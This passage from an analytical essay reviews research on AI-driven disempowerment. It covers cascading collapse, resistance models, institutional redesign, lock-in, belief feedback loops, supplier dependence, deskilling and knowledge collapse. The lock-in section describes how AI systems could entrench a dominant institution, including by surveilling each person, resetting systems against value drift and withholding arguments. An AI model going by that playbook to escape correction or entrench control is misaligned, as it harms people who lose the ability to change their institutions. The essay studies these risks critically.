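In a thought experiment set in 2040, fake videos and personalised propaganda have made people distrust what they see. Governments watch their citizens closely, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and automated trading has made markets unstable. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, and people who no longer trust officials or the news riot. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Society might have got through the same blackout if markets had been stable and people had trusted officials.

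One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected than any earlier civilisation, and cites the COVID-19 pandemic to show how quickly a crisis can spread. But most economies and public services recovered within a few years, so the pandemic is better evidence for rapid spread than for permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh offers the scenario as an illustration, without estimating its probability, and proposes computer simulations to study how the harms would interact.

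In Kasirzadeh's account, society becomes less resilient, so backup power and public trust would clearly help. In the other account, the end state might be very resilient, because a government that needed neither taxpayers nor soldiers would be hard to remove. Making institutions better at withstanding shocks would not solve that problem, and could make it worse if governments did so by replacing people.

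### Opposition, conflict and reversal

Both accounts may underestimate how strongly people would resist. Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that they include feedback that reinforces the danger but none that restrains it, so in them society slides towards disaster with little opposition. But people have resisted new technology before. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers later destroyed threshing machines. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded limits on the use of AI, and other opponents of AI have held hunger strikes or tried to corrupt its training data.

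Jedlička expects these conflicts to grow. People whose living depends on AI may form one political bloc, and those who have lost work or independence because of it may form another. A uniform worldwide decline seems unlikely, because the European Union has a tradition of protecting workers and China's Communist Party can control how companies deploy AI.

People might even act before the technology arrives. A sound bank can fail if enough customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Similarly, a widespread belief that AI will soon surpass people could cause political upheaval, which could speed up AI development, slow it down or stop it. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity". By this reasoning, a warning about disempowerment could help prevent it. The figures on layoffs could also matter politically, even if they are poor evidence of AI's true effect, because people will act on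 what they believe caused the job losses.

Both accounts give opposition some attention, but neither explains when it would succeed. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and asks when stabilising feedback could no longer contain the damage. In one of Kasirzadeh's examples, citizens' resistance to surveillance makes the problem worse because governments respond with more of it. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and revolution, and say that people can still intervene.

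The best reply to Jedlička is that successful resistance often depends on the very influence that people would be losing. The screenwriters had bargaining power because the studios could not easily make films and programmes without them. A simple model with invented numbers shows why this matters. Let L be the percentage of their influence that people have lost, and let AI remove a further d points each year. Opposition grows as people lose more, but it also becomes less effective because they have less power left:

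yearly change in L = d − 0.2 × L × (1 − L/100)

In this model, opposition restores the most influence, 5 points a year, when people have lost half of theirs. The outcome depends on how d compares with that maximum.

| Points AI removes each year (d) | Where the loss settles | Loss beyond which people can't recover | Extra loss from a shock that would tip the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 20% | 80% | 60 points |
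| 4.8 | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| 6 | It keeps growing | None, because there is no stable level | None needed |

In the first row, opposition works, as Jedlička expects. The second row resembles Kasirzadeh's account, because the steady pressure has not caused a collapse but a much smaller shock now would. In the third row, people resist for decades and still lose. The loss takes about nineteen years to grow from 40% to 60%, which is slow enough for many observers to conclude that the opposition has succeeded. The loss then speeds up again.

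Once opposition is included, decline therefore depends on how early and how strongly people resist. Jedlička's point about anticipation matters because people who act early can reduce d while they still have most of their influence. Many Americans already think that AI is developing too fast, though their concern has not yet slowed it much. Jedlička also concedes that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades, and that the gradual loss of control could continue for a long time before unrest broke out.

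### Controlling outcomes without controlling AI

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, whereas much of the debate about losing control concerns whether people can restrain AI systems. By their definition, a shepherd with a good dog controls the flock without directing each sheep. People could likewise keep control of something that matters to them, such as the food supply, without directly controlling every AI system involved in it.

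Chin and colleagues list four requirements for this kind of control. People must be able to set and change goals, they must have a working loop of observing, deciding and acting, they must have enough capacity to deal with disruptions, and the parts of the system must work towards compatible goals. A food ministry might let AI plan every delivery but keep its own inspectors, the legal power to release reserves, and enough warehouses, lorries and drivers to distribute them. It could pay suppliers for food that reaches the shops instead of for orders they process. If the AI failed or began to pursue a different goal, the ministry would notice the shortage and feed people by other means.

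Under this definition, people can also lose control without AI gaining any. If claimants flood a court with easily produced fake evidence, the judges may no longer be able to decide cases properly, even though no AI has gained control of the court.

This approach responds well to the fear that people must understand and supervise every system, but it helps less with the problem that Kulveit and colleagues raise. Inspectors and spare lorries cost money, and a government under competitive pressure may cut them. More importantly, ministers have to want everyone to eat. If they no longer depended on the public, they could control the food supply very well and use it to reward their supporters. Chin and colleagues recognise this difficulty. They insist on asking who is in control, and they note that a government can gain control at its people's expense.

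### Which institutions would need a new basis

If all four premises are true, adaptation will not be enough for institutions that serve people mainly because they depend on those people. For example, a government could respond to falling wages by retraining workers, which makes sense if other jobs remain. But if AI does almost all work better and more cheaply, retraining will not restore the government's financial reason to care about its citizens, and it would need another reason.

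Not every institution has to be replaced. One test is what would happen if an institution's leaders ignored the public and AI did the work of the staff. A state funded by AI profits would keep its revenue even if it neglected its citizens, so the welfare system would need a new basis. An automated police force would follow orders that human officers might refuse, so it would need another check on its use. A civil court is different because it has never relied on the labour of the people who bring claims. Its fairness comes from secure tenure for judges, published reasons and the right to appeal. It can keep all of these while changing its procedures, as long as the government still obeys its rulings.

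Parliaments rely partly on explicit control through elections, which can continue when few people work, but they also depend on officials and soldiers to respect the results. A country might therefore keep its parliament and courts while replacing the way it raises money, shares income and restrains its armed forces. This would fit Folke and colleagues' idea that people can transform parts of a system to preserve the whole.

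The new basis could be a constitutional right to a share of the income from AI, or public ownership of some of the systems. But a right is worth little if nobody can make the government respect it. If the argument is sound, such rights should be secured while employers and governments still need people. Workers who demanded a share of AI income now could back the demand by threatening to strike, but the threat would be empty once employers no longer needed them. If the premise about replacement is wrong, and AI leaves plenty of valuable work for people, most institutions could manage by adapting. The American figures for 2026 are consistent with either possibility.

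## Lock-in and the loss of later choices

A constitutional right to a share of AI income would protect people best if later governments could not easily repeal it. But that would also make any mistakes in its details hard to correct. Both are forms of lock-in, where an arrangement has become very difficult or impossible to change, even if most people want to change it.

### What counts as lock-in

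An arrangement can be stable without being locked in. England has had juries for centuries, but Parliament could abolish them with an ordinary law. An arrangement may also last because it is popular, in which case its survival is little evidence of whether people could get rid of it. A high switching cost doesn't create lock-in either if somebody can pay it. Sweden's switch from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967 was expensive, but the government could afford it.

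In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) define lock-in as the moment when real uncertainty about some feature of the long-term future gives way to a much smaller set of likely outcomes. They base the definition on probability because it is hard to determine what "could" be changed when an AI system has been built to dislike certain changes. They concede that their definition does not distinguish a rash, permanent decision from one that a thoughtful society has settled on. That difference matters a great deal for courts and tax systems, so it is better to keep asking whether people could change the arrangement if they wanted to.

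### How early accidents come to last

Lock-in often starts with a choice that nobody thought important. *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) explains this through increasing returns, in which each step in one direction makes another more likely, and calls such processes path-dependent. Many markets work the other way. When the oil price rises, people use less oil and drill for more, which brings the price back down.

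Pierson's illustration, which draws on the economist Brian Arthur, is an urn containing one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. If the first ball is red, the chance of drawing red again rises from a half to two thirds. After two draws the urn holds four balls, and the chance that three of them are red is:

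½ × ⅔ = ⅓

The chance of three black balls is also a third, which leaves a third for two of each. Every possible number of red balls remains equally likely after any number of draws, so nobody can tell at the start whether red will end up at 5% or 95%.

The proportions soon settle, however. With two balls in the urn, one of them red, drawing a red ball raises the red share from 50% to 67%. With a hundred balls, half of them red, drawing a red ball raises it only to 50.5%. If 80 of the first 100 balls are red, the red share will probably end up between about 72% and 87%, however many more draws follow.

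Intervening late is therefore much less effective. Adding ten black balls at the start raises the black share from 50% to 92%. Adding ten when the urn holds 800 red and 200 black balls raises it from 20% to 21%. Arthur also pointed out that the winning option may turn out worse in the long run than one people gave up early on.

Pierson thinks politics is especially prone to lock-in, partly because people design formal institutions to resist change and partly because those in power can use their authority to gain more.

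Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, identifies several ways in which the urn model can mislead. In the urn, the chance of drawing red depends only on how many balls of each colour were drawn before, but in history the order of events often matters too. A country that trains independent auditors and then automates its tax office may end up with better oversight than one that automates first and has nobody left to train the auditors.

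Page also shows that constraints can cause path dependence, even without increasing returns. During the Second World War, the US government stopped firms from raising wages but let them improve benefits, so employers competed for workers by offering health insurance. Unions and workers came to expect it, and the health system that developed catered to firms more than to individuals.

Page also distinguishes history that affects each step of a process from history that affects where the process ends. The 1848 gold strike in California changed who moved west and when, but people would probably have settled there anyway. Similarly, chance may decide which company supplies a ministry's AI, while competition leads nearly every ministry to adopt some form of AI. In that case, choosing a different supplier early on would prevent lock-in to that company, but ministries would still adopt AI.

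### The rigidity trap

An institution can also lose its choices by becoming very good at one way of working. *Navigating the adaptive cycle* (Fath, Dean and Katzmair, 2015) describes the "rigidity trap", in which an organisation has refined its processes so far that it has little room for anything new. A few members hold most of the influence, and there is little variety in who does the work or how.

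Suppose a benefits office sends every claim through one AI system. It closes its regional branches, drops its paper forms and reassigns the staff who handled unusual cases. Each step makes the office faster and cheaper to run, so its performance figures may look best when it has the fewest alternatives to the system. If a new law then requires a kind of judgement that the system can't make, the office has no other method of handling claims that it could expand.

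Fath and colleagues recommend keeping a variety of people and methods, holding spare resources, limiting the rate of growth and allowing small disturbances that give people practice in responding. They cite a study of New York's response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, in which secondary and tertiary coordinators helped keep vital functions going. An efficiency review before the attacks might have judged some of these coordinators redundant. Walker and colleagues similarly suspect that the capacity to transform depends on diversity in education, expertise, occupations and institutions.

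Using a mathematical model, *Adaptive Capacity and Traps* (Carpenter and Brock, 2008) finds that too much control erodes the ability to adapt and raises the risk of catastrophic breakdown. But with too little control, people can't bring ideas and resources together to solve a problem. A benefits office that let every branch choose its own software might escape the rigidity trap created by too much control, then be unable to carry out any reform. The model is too general to show how much variety a real office needs.

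In these accounts, a rigid system eventually breaks, which does harm but gives people a chance to build something else. AI might remove that chance by making rigid systems durable.

### How AI could make lock-in last

Regimes meant to last forever have fallen to foreign armies, disputed successions and revolts by their own soldiers. Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove each of these threats. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person. They claim that very long-lasting institutions would become feasible, but say much less about how likely anyone is to build one.

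The argument that AI could make lock-in possible begins with how an institution might preserve its goals. Written constitutions leave gaps, and nobody can ask the Bible's writers what they think of a new technology. An institution could instead store an AI mind that had learned its founders' aims in detail, and consult it about cases they never foresaw.

The institution would then need to keep that mind intact. Computers can do this by storing several copies and correcting any that disagree with the majority. If each copy of a digit has a 1% chance of error between checks, and errors are independent, the chance that at least two of three copies are wrong is:

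3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%

With five copies, the chance of a wrong majority falls to about 0.001%. Keeping copies on different continents also protects them from local disasters.

The institution would also need AI systems that faithfully pursued the goal, and no one yet knows how to guarantee this. Finnveden and colleagues think solving an easier version of the problem would be enough, because the systems would not have to be smarter than people and a dominant institution could use slow, expensive checks.

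Even faithful systems might change as they learned, so the institution would have to prevent drift. It could regularly reset them to a tested version. For an important decision, it could run several copies of the original mind, describe the case differently to each, and follow the majority. If some argument kept changing the copies' minds, the institution could keep that argument from them. At the extreme, it could halt progress in philosophy and technology.

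Finally, the institution would have to withstand opponents. If AI did all its essential work, including military work, no strike or mutiny could bring it down. It could assign an AI system to watch each person. Its AI officials would not age, so it would not need human successors. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such an institution could last for millions of years on Earth, and plausibly for trillions in space.

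Ending human succession may matter less than it seems. The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which Finnveden and colleagues also cite, suggests that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. Most dictators evidently lose power in other ways, so a regime would gain more by no longer needing human supporters who might turn against it.

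### Does lasting lock-in need a single dominant power?

A small state could store its goals, copy them and reset its AI systems without controlling anyone else, but it could not prevent invasion that way. Preventing invasion, the last step, assumes an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance, although a coalition of most of the world's powers could set one up. The other steps also depend partly on dominance, because a state with strong rivals may be unable to wait for slow checks on its AI, and it would fall behind if it froze its own technology.

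Competition is a serious objection to the claim that AI could lock in one set of values, because new technologies have often favoured some values over others. Farming drew people into larger settlements and favoured hierarchy, and printing helped Protestantism spread. Finnveden and colleagues reply that once one coalition dominates and commands any number of loyal AI systems, no invention would let a powerless group overtake it. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain how a coalition would achieve dominance. They suggest that rival powers might jointly build AI to enforce a compromise, which would require an agreement far more ambitious than any existing treaty on AI.

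They are less sure about preventing values from drifting than about preserving information or resisting opponents. People's values seem to be mixed in with their habits and knowledge, and if the same is true of AI, learning new facts could occasionally change its values. They worry little about natural disasters, since AI doesn't need crops and the copies would be far apart. They worry more about cybersecurity, because centralised power might allow one attack to cause problems worldwide. Such an attack would also undermine the calculation above, because copies that share a software flaw don't fail independently.

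Holden Karnofsky argued that this century could shape the very distant future. He later counted lock-in among the weakest parts of that argument, in *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), and called the original treatment "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden and colleagues have since supplied much of the missing detail, but their conclusion still depends on AI systems whose goals people can fix reliably.

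An arrangement that nobody could change for eighty years would bind almost everyone now alive for the rest of their lives, so lock-in could matter without lasting a million years. A government might also bring about lock-in without aiming for permanence. Finnveden and colleagues note that if AI made wars and shifts of power much more frequent, leaders might invest in stability just to last through their own lifetimes, and extending it further could then take little extra effort.

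### When people and AI learn from each other

Beliefs can become locked in without any government enforcing them. AI models learn from what people write, people learn from the models' answers, and developers train the next models on what those people write. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) ask in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* whether this loop could make a whole population confident of something false.

In one mathematical model, people try to estimate an unknown number. Each person takes noisy measurements and tells an AI adviser what they believe. The adviser combines these beliefs and reports the result to everyone. People treat this result as independent evidence, although it already contains their own opinions, so they count the same evidence twice. The adviser then learns from their inflated confidence and passes it on in its next report.

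The outcome depends on how much weight an old belief keeps after one trip round the loop:

weight kept = number of people × AI's trust in each person × each person's trust in the AI

A trust of 1 means treating someone else's belief as equally reliable as one's own. If there are 100 people and both kinds of trust are 0.09, the weight kept is 0.81, so early errors fade and everyone converges on the truth. If both are 0.12, the weight kept is 1.44, so the weight of an early error grows by 44% on each trip, while new measurements add only a constant amount. Whenever the weight kept is above 1, the group is certain to miss the truth, and chance events at the start determine the result, as they do with the urn.

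Millions of users may not be enough to cross the threshold of 1, because people probably give less weight to each opinion as the group grows. The basic model also leaves out fact-checking and knowledge that AI gets from sources other than its users. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge both factors but leave open how strongly they would counteract the loop.

Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in which a small OpenAI language model played 100 people and the authority they consulted. The simulated people started with opinions from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline would benefit future generations. On all four topics, their views converged near one end of the scale. This shows that the loop can operate through ordinary language as well as numbers. But the researchers told the simulated people how far to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence, so real people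 might behave quite differently.

Their third test used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between people and ChatGPT models over about a year. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in the messages people wrote. That variety fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo. They also looked at three dates when a new version replaced an old one. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three.

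The study's results were weaker when it followed the most active 1% of users individually. All six measures of variety fell after chatbot updates, but only two of the drops were statistically significant, and the study's main measure was not one of them. The cause of the drops is uncertain. People may have used the new versions for different tasks, for example. The drops also do not establish lock-in, because the data do not show whether anyone came to believe something false or could no longer be persuaded otherwise. The study is a good reason to run randomised experiments, but not yet a reason to think that chatbots have locked in anyone's beliefs.

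### Can a public office leave its AI supplier?

Dependence on a supplier is a more ordinary form of lock-in that public offices can already face. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026), a review of research on national control over AI, uses "retained option value" to mean the practical alternatives that remain after an institution commits to a technology. An office that wants to leave its cloud provider may have to rewrite its software, move large stores of data, replace the systems that check users' identities, rebuild the AI models it has tuned and retrain its staff. A government can therefore keep full legal authority over a service and still be unable to change provider without interrupting it.

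Buying from a domestic company doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because a model that runs on local computers may still depend on foreign chips, software tools or updates. The benefits office's ability to leave would depend mainly on its contract, its staff's skills and its records.

| | The office can probably leave if | It may be stuck if |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The supplier must hand over data and tuned models, and keep the service running during the move | The supplier owns the tuned models and can switch off the service when the contract ends |
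| Skills | Some staff can check decisions, specify a replacement and handle urgent claims themselves | Only the supplier's engineers understand the system |
| Records | The office holds past claims, decisions and reasons in a format that other software can read | The supplier holds them in a format of its own |

A weakness in any row can be enough to prevent a move. A good contract helps little if nobody in the office can specify a replacement, and skilled staff can't reconstruct the reasons for a million past decisions if the office never kept them.

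The cost of leaving also tends to rise. Suppose another supplier would save the office £2 million a year over a five-year contract, or £10 million in total. Moving now would cost £4 million, and each year of delay adds £1.5 million as staff build more of their work around the old system:

cost of moving after t years = 4 + 1.5 × t

Moving now would save £6 million overall, but waiting four years to move would save nothing. This is an increasing-returns process, but the office is not yet locked in, because the government could still pay for the move if it had a strong reason, such as evidence that the system wrongly refused disabled claimants. The office would be locked in if it had no affordable way to keep paying benefits during the move.

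Nobody knows how many public bodies are near that point. Tran examined indicators from the OECD, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, and found that they mostly do not measure how feasible exit is. A ministry could learn more by asking each of its offices for a costed exit plan than by counting how many of them use AI.

### Waiting, acting early and being able to go back

A decision is reversible if the earlier arrangement can be restored in practice. A law that lets a minister cancel an AI system is not enough if the people who used to do the work have left or lost their skills. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* likewise lists replacements for the AI among the things that can keep delegation from becoming permanent.

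Reversibility matters because both waiting and acting early can cause lock-in. If a legislature waits, existing arrangements may become harder to change, for example because companies that profit from low taxes on AI become too influential to tax. New arrangements may also form without anyone choosing them, as each ministry signs its own contract and each firm stops training junior staff. But a legislature that acts early knows less about AI and may make a mistake permanent.

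Suppose a country wants to replace wage taxes with a new system, and a permanent failure would cause a loss of 100 units. If it chooses a design now, it has a 40% chance of choosing badly. If it waits five years, that chance falls to 10%, but there is a 30% chance that opponents will be able to block any change by then. These figures are invented.

| Choice | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Act now, with no way back | 0.4 × 100 = 40 |
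| Wait five years, then act with no way back | 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 100 = 37 |
| Act now, and undo a mistake at a cost of 20 | 0.4 × 20 = 8 |

The first two results are so close that reasonable people could disagree about whether to wait. If the chance of a blocked reform were 40% instead of 30%, the expected loss from waiting would be 46, and acting now would be better. Being able to undo a mistake matters much more than the choice of date, but this advantage shrinks if reversal is unreliable. If reversal worked only half the time, the expected loss in the last row would rise from 8 to 24.

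Reversibility also lets opponents undo good reforms, so it matters who can reverse a decision. A constitution could let voters change a right to AI income by referendum but prevent ministers from suspending it. Finnveden and colleagues similarly suggest, on a much larger scale, that an institution could be stable against all sources of change except those that people endorse, such as democratic voting.

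Some decisions also remove the means of reversing them. If a town's trial of an AI benefits service fails, the council can cancel it, provided the town has kept its staff and records. Replacing a country's soldiers with autonomous weapons would be harder to reverse, because a government that misused the weapons would also be the one that had to give them up.

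## Tipping points in human skill and shared knowledge

A benefits office can stop using its AI system only if enough people can still decide claims. If staff lost that ability slowly and steadily, managers could watch it decline and start retraining whenever they chose. But in two mathematical models from 2026, a small improvement in AI can cause a large loss of human ability that is hard to reverse. One model covers the skill that people keep through practice, and the other covers the general knowledge that members of a profession build up together.

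### How delegation wears skill away

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, assume that learning requires some existing skill, that it requires practice, and that people forget what they don't use. Their first equation combines these assumptions:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

H is human skill, from 0 (none) to 1 (full competence), and dH/dt is how fast it changes. D is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI. The part before the minus sign is learning, and α sets its speed. People learn faster when they already have some skill (H + ε), more slowly as they approach mastery (1 − H), and only from the tasks they still do themselves (1 − D). The constant ε, set at 0.01, lets a complete beginner start learning. The part after the minus sign is forgetting, and β sets its speed. People forget faster when they have more skill and when they delegate more tasks.

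Suppose an office fixes the level of delegation by rule. If we ignore ε, skill settles where learning and forgetting balance:

remaining skill = 1 − (β/α) × D/(1 − D)

If β/α is 0.25, skill settles at 0.75 when people delegate half their work, at about 0.42 when they delegate 70%, and at zero when they delegate 80%. Because skill falls faster as delegation rises, managers who judged the danger by the early stages would underestimate it. Park and colleagues use a β/α of 0.6 in their simulations, so skill reaches zero at 62.5% delegation.

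This decline is steep, but it is not yet a tipping point, because skill would return to 0.75 if the office cut delegation from 70% back to 50%.

### Why the same AI can lead to opposite outcomes

In practice, people choose how much to delegate, and their choice depends partly on how good they are at the work. The second equation describes this:

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

K is the AI's capability, on the same scale as human skill. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are, and γ sets how strongly they respond to the difference. They also copy one another, so delegation depends on D̄, the average delegation across the population, and δ, the strength of the social pressure. The factor (1 − D)D keeps delegation between 0 and 1.

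If everyone delegates the same share, delegation falls only when:

H − K > (δ/γ) × D

People therefore return to doing the work themselves only if they outperform the AI by some margin, and that margin grows as delegation spreads. Imagine two hospital departments that each delegate 10% of their scans to an AI with a capability of 0.8. Suppose they learn, forget and delegate at the rates used in the simulations, where δ and γ are equal. Doctors in Department A have a skill of 0.95, so they beat the AI by 0.15. This is more than the required margin of 0.10, so they delegate less and less and end up with full skill. Doctors in Department B have a skill of 0.85 and beat the AI by only 0.05. They delegate more and practise less, which gives them more reason to delegate, until they delegate everything and lose their skill.

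The departments started in different basins of attraction. A better AI shrinks the basin that leads to full skill. At K = 1 that basin disappears, because nobody can outperform an AI that matches a fully competent person.

Like Lake Veluwe, the model shows strong hysteresis. Giving Department B a worse AI, with a capability of 0.5, would not restore its doctors' skill, because even that AI would now outperform them. The hospital would have to remove the AI or make the doctors practise.

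Park and colleagues argue that recovering lost skill could take centuries. They estimate that people with no skill would need about 2,000 time units to regain half of full competence, even with all AI removed. But solving their equation with their own rates gives about 92 units, because learning speeds up as skill returns. When people delegate everything to AI, they lose half of full skill in about 23 units. Recovery in this model therefore takes roughly four times as long as loss, which would be a serious problem for a hospital but is far from permanent.

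### A threshold near 0.85

To find out how good AI must be to cause a collapse, Park and colleagues simulated 100 people over 200 time steps, with random variation and an AI that failed 5% of the time. They repeated this 50 times for each level of AI capability.

| AI capability (K) | Average human skill at the end |
|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.594 |
| 0.90 | 0.162 |
| 0.95 | 0.045 |

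Between 0.85 and 0.90, a small improvement in the AI removes almost three quarters of the remaining skill. When the researchers varied the other numbers in the model, the threshold stayed between about 0.82 and 0.92, and it was lower when AI could do a wider range of tasks. This would explain why calculators did little harm, since they are nearly perfect at arithmetic but replace only a tiny part of people's mental work. In the model, spending the saved time on another skill helps only while AI is much worse at that skill.

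In the equations alone, full skill remains a stable outcome until K reaches 1, rather than 0.85. Park and colleagues attribute the difference to random variation, which pushes some people into the other basin early. The starting point probably matters too, because the simulated people begin with a skill of about 0.8, so an AI at 0.85 outperforms most of them from the first step. A profession whose members start near full competence might withstand a better AI. The simulations also hold K constant, whereas real AI keeps improving, which could add rate-induced tipping if people can't adjust fast enough.

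To place real AI systems on this scale, Park and colleagues divide a model's test score by human experts' score and cap the result at 1. They average the results for four tests covering general knowledge, programming, medical licensing and the American bar exam. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scores 0.57, and GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 0.86. By this measure, AI passed the threshold more than three years ago.

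Exam scores are a poor measure of the ability to do a whole job, and Park and colleagues treat their ratios as upper bounds. GPT-4's position also depends on a single test, because a lower estimate of its bar exam result lowers the average to 0.83. Later models score at least 0.94, however, so if the simulation is right, skill should already be collapsing wherever people delegate freely. This prediction is hard to test because the simulation's time steps don't correspond to months or years. Most US employees also still don't use AI at work every day, and people who rarely use it can't lose much skill to it, however capable it is.

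### The fit to school scores

Park and colleagues' main test against data uses 102 mathematics results from PISA, an international assessment of school students run by the OECD. The results come from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. With three adjustable numbers, their model accounts for 94.6% of the variation in scores.

This support is weaker than it appears. The researchers used only the first equation, with internet adoption standing in for delegation, so the fit can't support the claim of two stable outcomes, which depends on the second equation. Scores also differ much more between countries than they changed within any one country, so assuming that each country stayed at its 2003 level might fit well too. The data end in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they reflect smartphones and search engines much more than AI.

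Scores may have fallen for other reasons, such as new curricula or the pandemic. The OECD average dropped from 500 to 472, and 17 of those 28 points came after 2018. Park and colleagues reply that the decline began before the pandemic and was steeper in countries with more internet use. But they accept that this doesn't prove a cause, and describe the threshold as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

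### Evidence from students, doctors and pilots

Several researchers have measured how people perform without AI after using it. Park and colleagues describe an experiment in which Bastani and colleagues gave students unrestricted access to GPT-4 in four 90-minute sessions. On a later exam without AI, these students scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. Another group used a version that gave hints instead of answers, which largely avoided the harm, according to *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration*. Because the experiment compared different students, the result suggests that the first group learned less, not that they forgot what they knew, but Park and colleagues use it to estimate a rate of forgetting.

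Endoscopists, the doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, provide a better test because they already had the skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, cites only one piece of direct evidence of lost skill, a study of 19 endoscopists in Poland by Budzyń and colleagues. In the three months before four centres introduced AI, the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. Every participant had done more than 2,000 of these procedures, according to The Hospitalist, so inexperience can't explain the drop. But this was a before-and-after comparison of 1,443 examinations, so a change in the mix of patients could account for some or all of the drop.

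*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
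|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change from the first phase to the last in either group. The trial could have missed a modest loss, partly because three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase.

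Both studies may be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when their unaided work got worse, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may fade once doctors stop using AI. If so, doctors can lose some skill to AI and still be far from the point where the loss becomes irreversible.

Airline pilots show that people can lose one part of a skill and keep another. In a simulator study that Park and colleagues cite, 38% of pilots who had long relied on autopilot failed basic tests of situational awareness, but they could still fly well by hand. Park and colleagues treat this as a 38% loss of skill over about 20 years, which assumes that nearly all the pilots would have passed at the start.

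None of these studies tests for a tipping point. Researchers could test for one by giving similar groups AI of different quality and checking whether skill drops sharply from one group to the next. They could then remove the AI and see whether the groups that lost the most skill regain it.

### Mandatory practice without AI

If the model is roughly right, regular practice could keep people out of the bad basin. Park and colleagues set AI capability at 0.9 and simulated rules that required people to do a fixed share of tasks without AI.

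| Share of tasks done without AI | Average human skill at the end |
|---|---|
| No rule | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

The researchers emphasise that the 20% rule preserves 92% more skill than no rule, but it would still leave people with less than a third of full competence. Only the 40% rule keeps them above half. AI failures preserve skill for the same reason mandatory practice does. When the AI is unavailable a quarter of the time, skill ends at 0.346 instead of 0.127.

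The cost depends on how much AI speeds up the work:

share of output lost = share of time without AI × (1 − 1/speed-up)

If AI doubles what people produce, working one day in five without it reduces the week's output by 10%. The loss can't exceed 20%, however large the speed-up. A firm might accept that loss to preserve a skill it needs in emergencies, though it would be at a disadvantage if its rivals did not do the same.

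In the Polish endoscopy study, doctors did 648 examinations without AI after it was introduced, but their detection rate still fell, so some unaided work may not be enough to maintain a skill. Practising without AI can also harm patients. In Norway, the less experienced doctors found polyps in nearly eight more of every 100 patients when they had AI. Hospitals could avoid this harm by having doctors practise on recorded examinations.

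The practice must also match the skills people are losing. The US Federal Aviation Administration sensibly recommends that pilots fly by hand more often during quiet parts of a flight. But the pilots in the simulator study had kept their hand-flying skills and lost awareness of what the aircraft was doing, so they would also need to practice keeping track of the flight.

### How accurate advice can erode shared knowledge

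Practice preserves an individual's skill, but professions also rely on knowledge that no single member could produce. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) distinguishes general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from context-specific knowledge, such as one patient's symptoms and history. A good decision needs both. In the paper's model, context-specific knowledge is worthless alone, because a doctor who knows everything about a patient but nothing about the disease can't choose a treatment.

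A doctor who works hard on a difficult case learns about that patient and also a little about the disease, and colleagues can later use that general knowledge. The doctor's reward comes almost entirely from treating the patient well. Economists call the benefit to colleagues an externality. Because people aren't rewarded for it, they put in less effort than would be best for everyone, even without AI.

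Suppose an AI system now gives accurate advice about each patient. The doctor has less reason to study the case, so colleagues learn less from it too. In the main version of the model, the AI itself adds nothing to general knowledge, which meanwhile goes out of date as new diseases and treatments appear. Acemoglu and colleagues measure general knowledge by its precision, which is 1 divided by people's uncertainty. It changes as follows:

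1/(knowledge next year) = 1/(knowledge now + knowledge added) + change in the world

Suppose, with invented numbers, that knowledge is 4, people add 1 each year, and change in the world contributes 0.05. The right-hand side of the equation is then 1/(4 + 1) + 0.05 = 0.25, or 1/4, so knowledge stays at 4. If AI permanently halves what people add, knowledge declines but levels off at about 2.9. It collapses only if people keep adding less as it declines. That may well happen, because studying a particular case of a disease is less useful when people understand less about the disease.

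### When knowledge collapses

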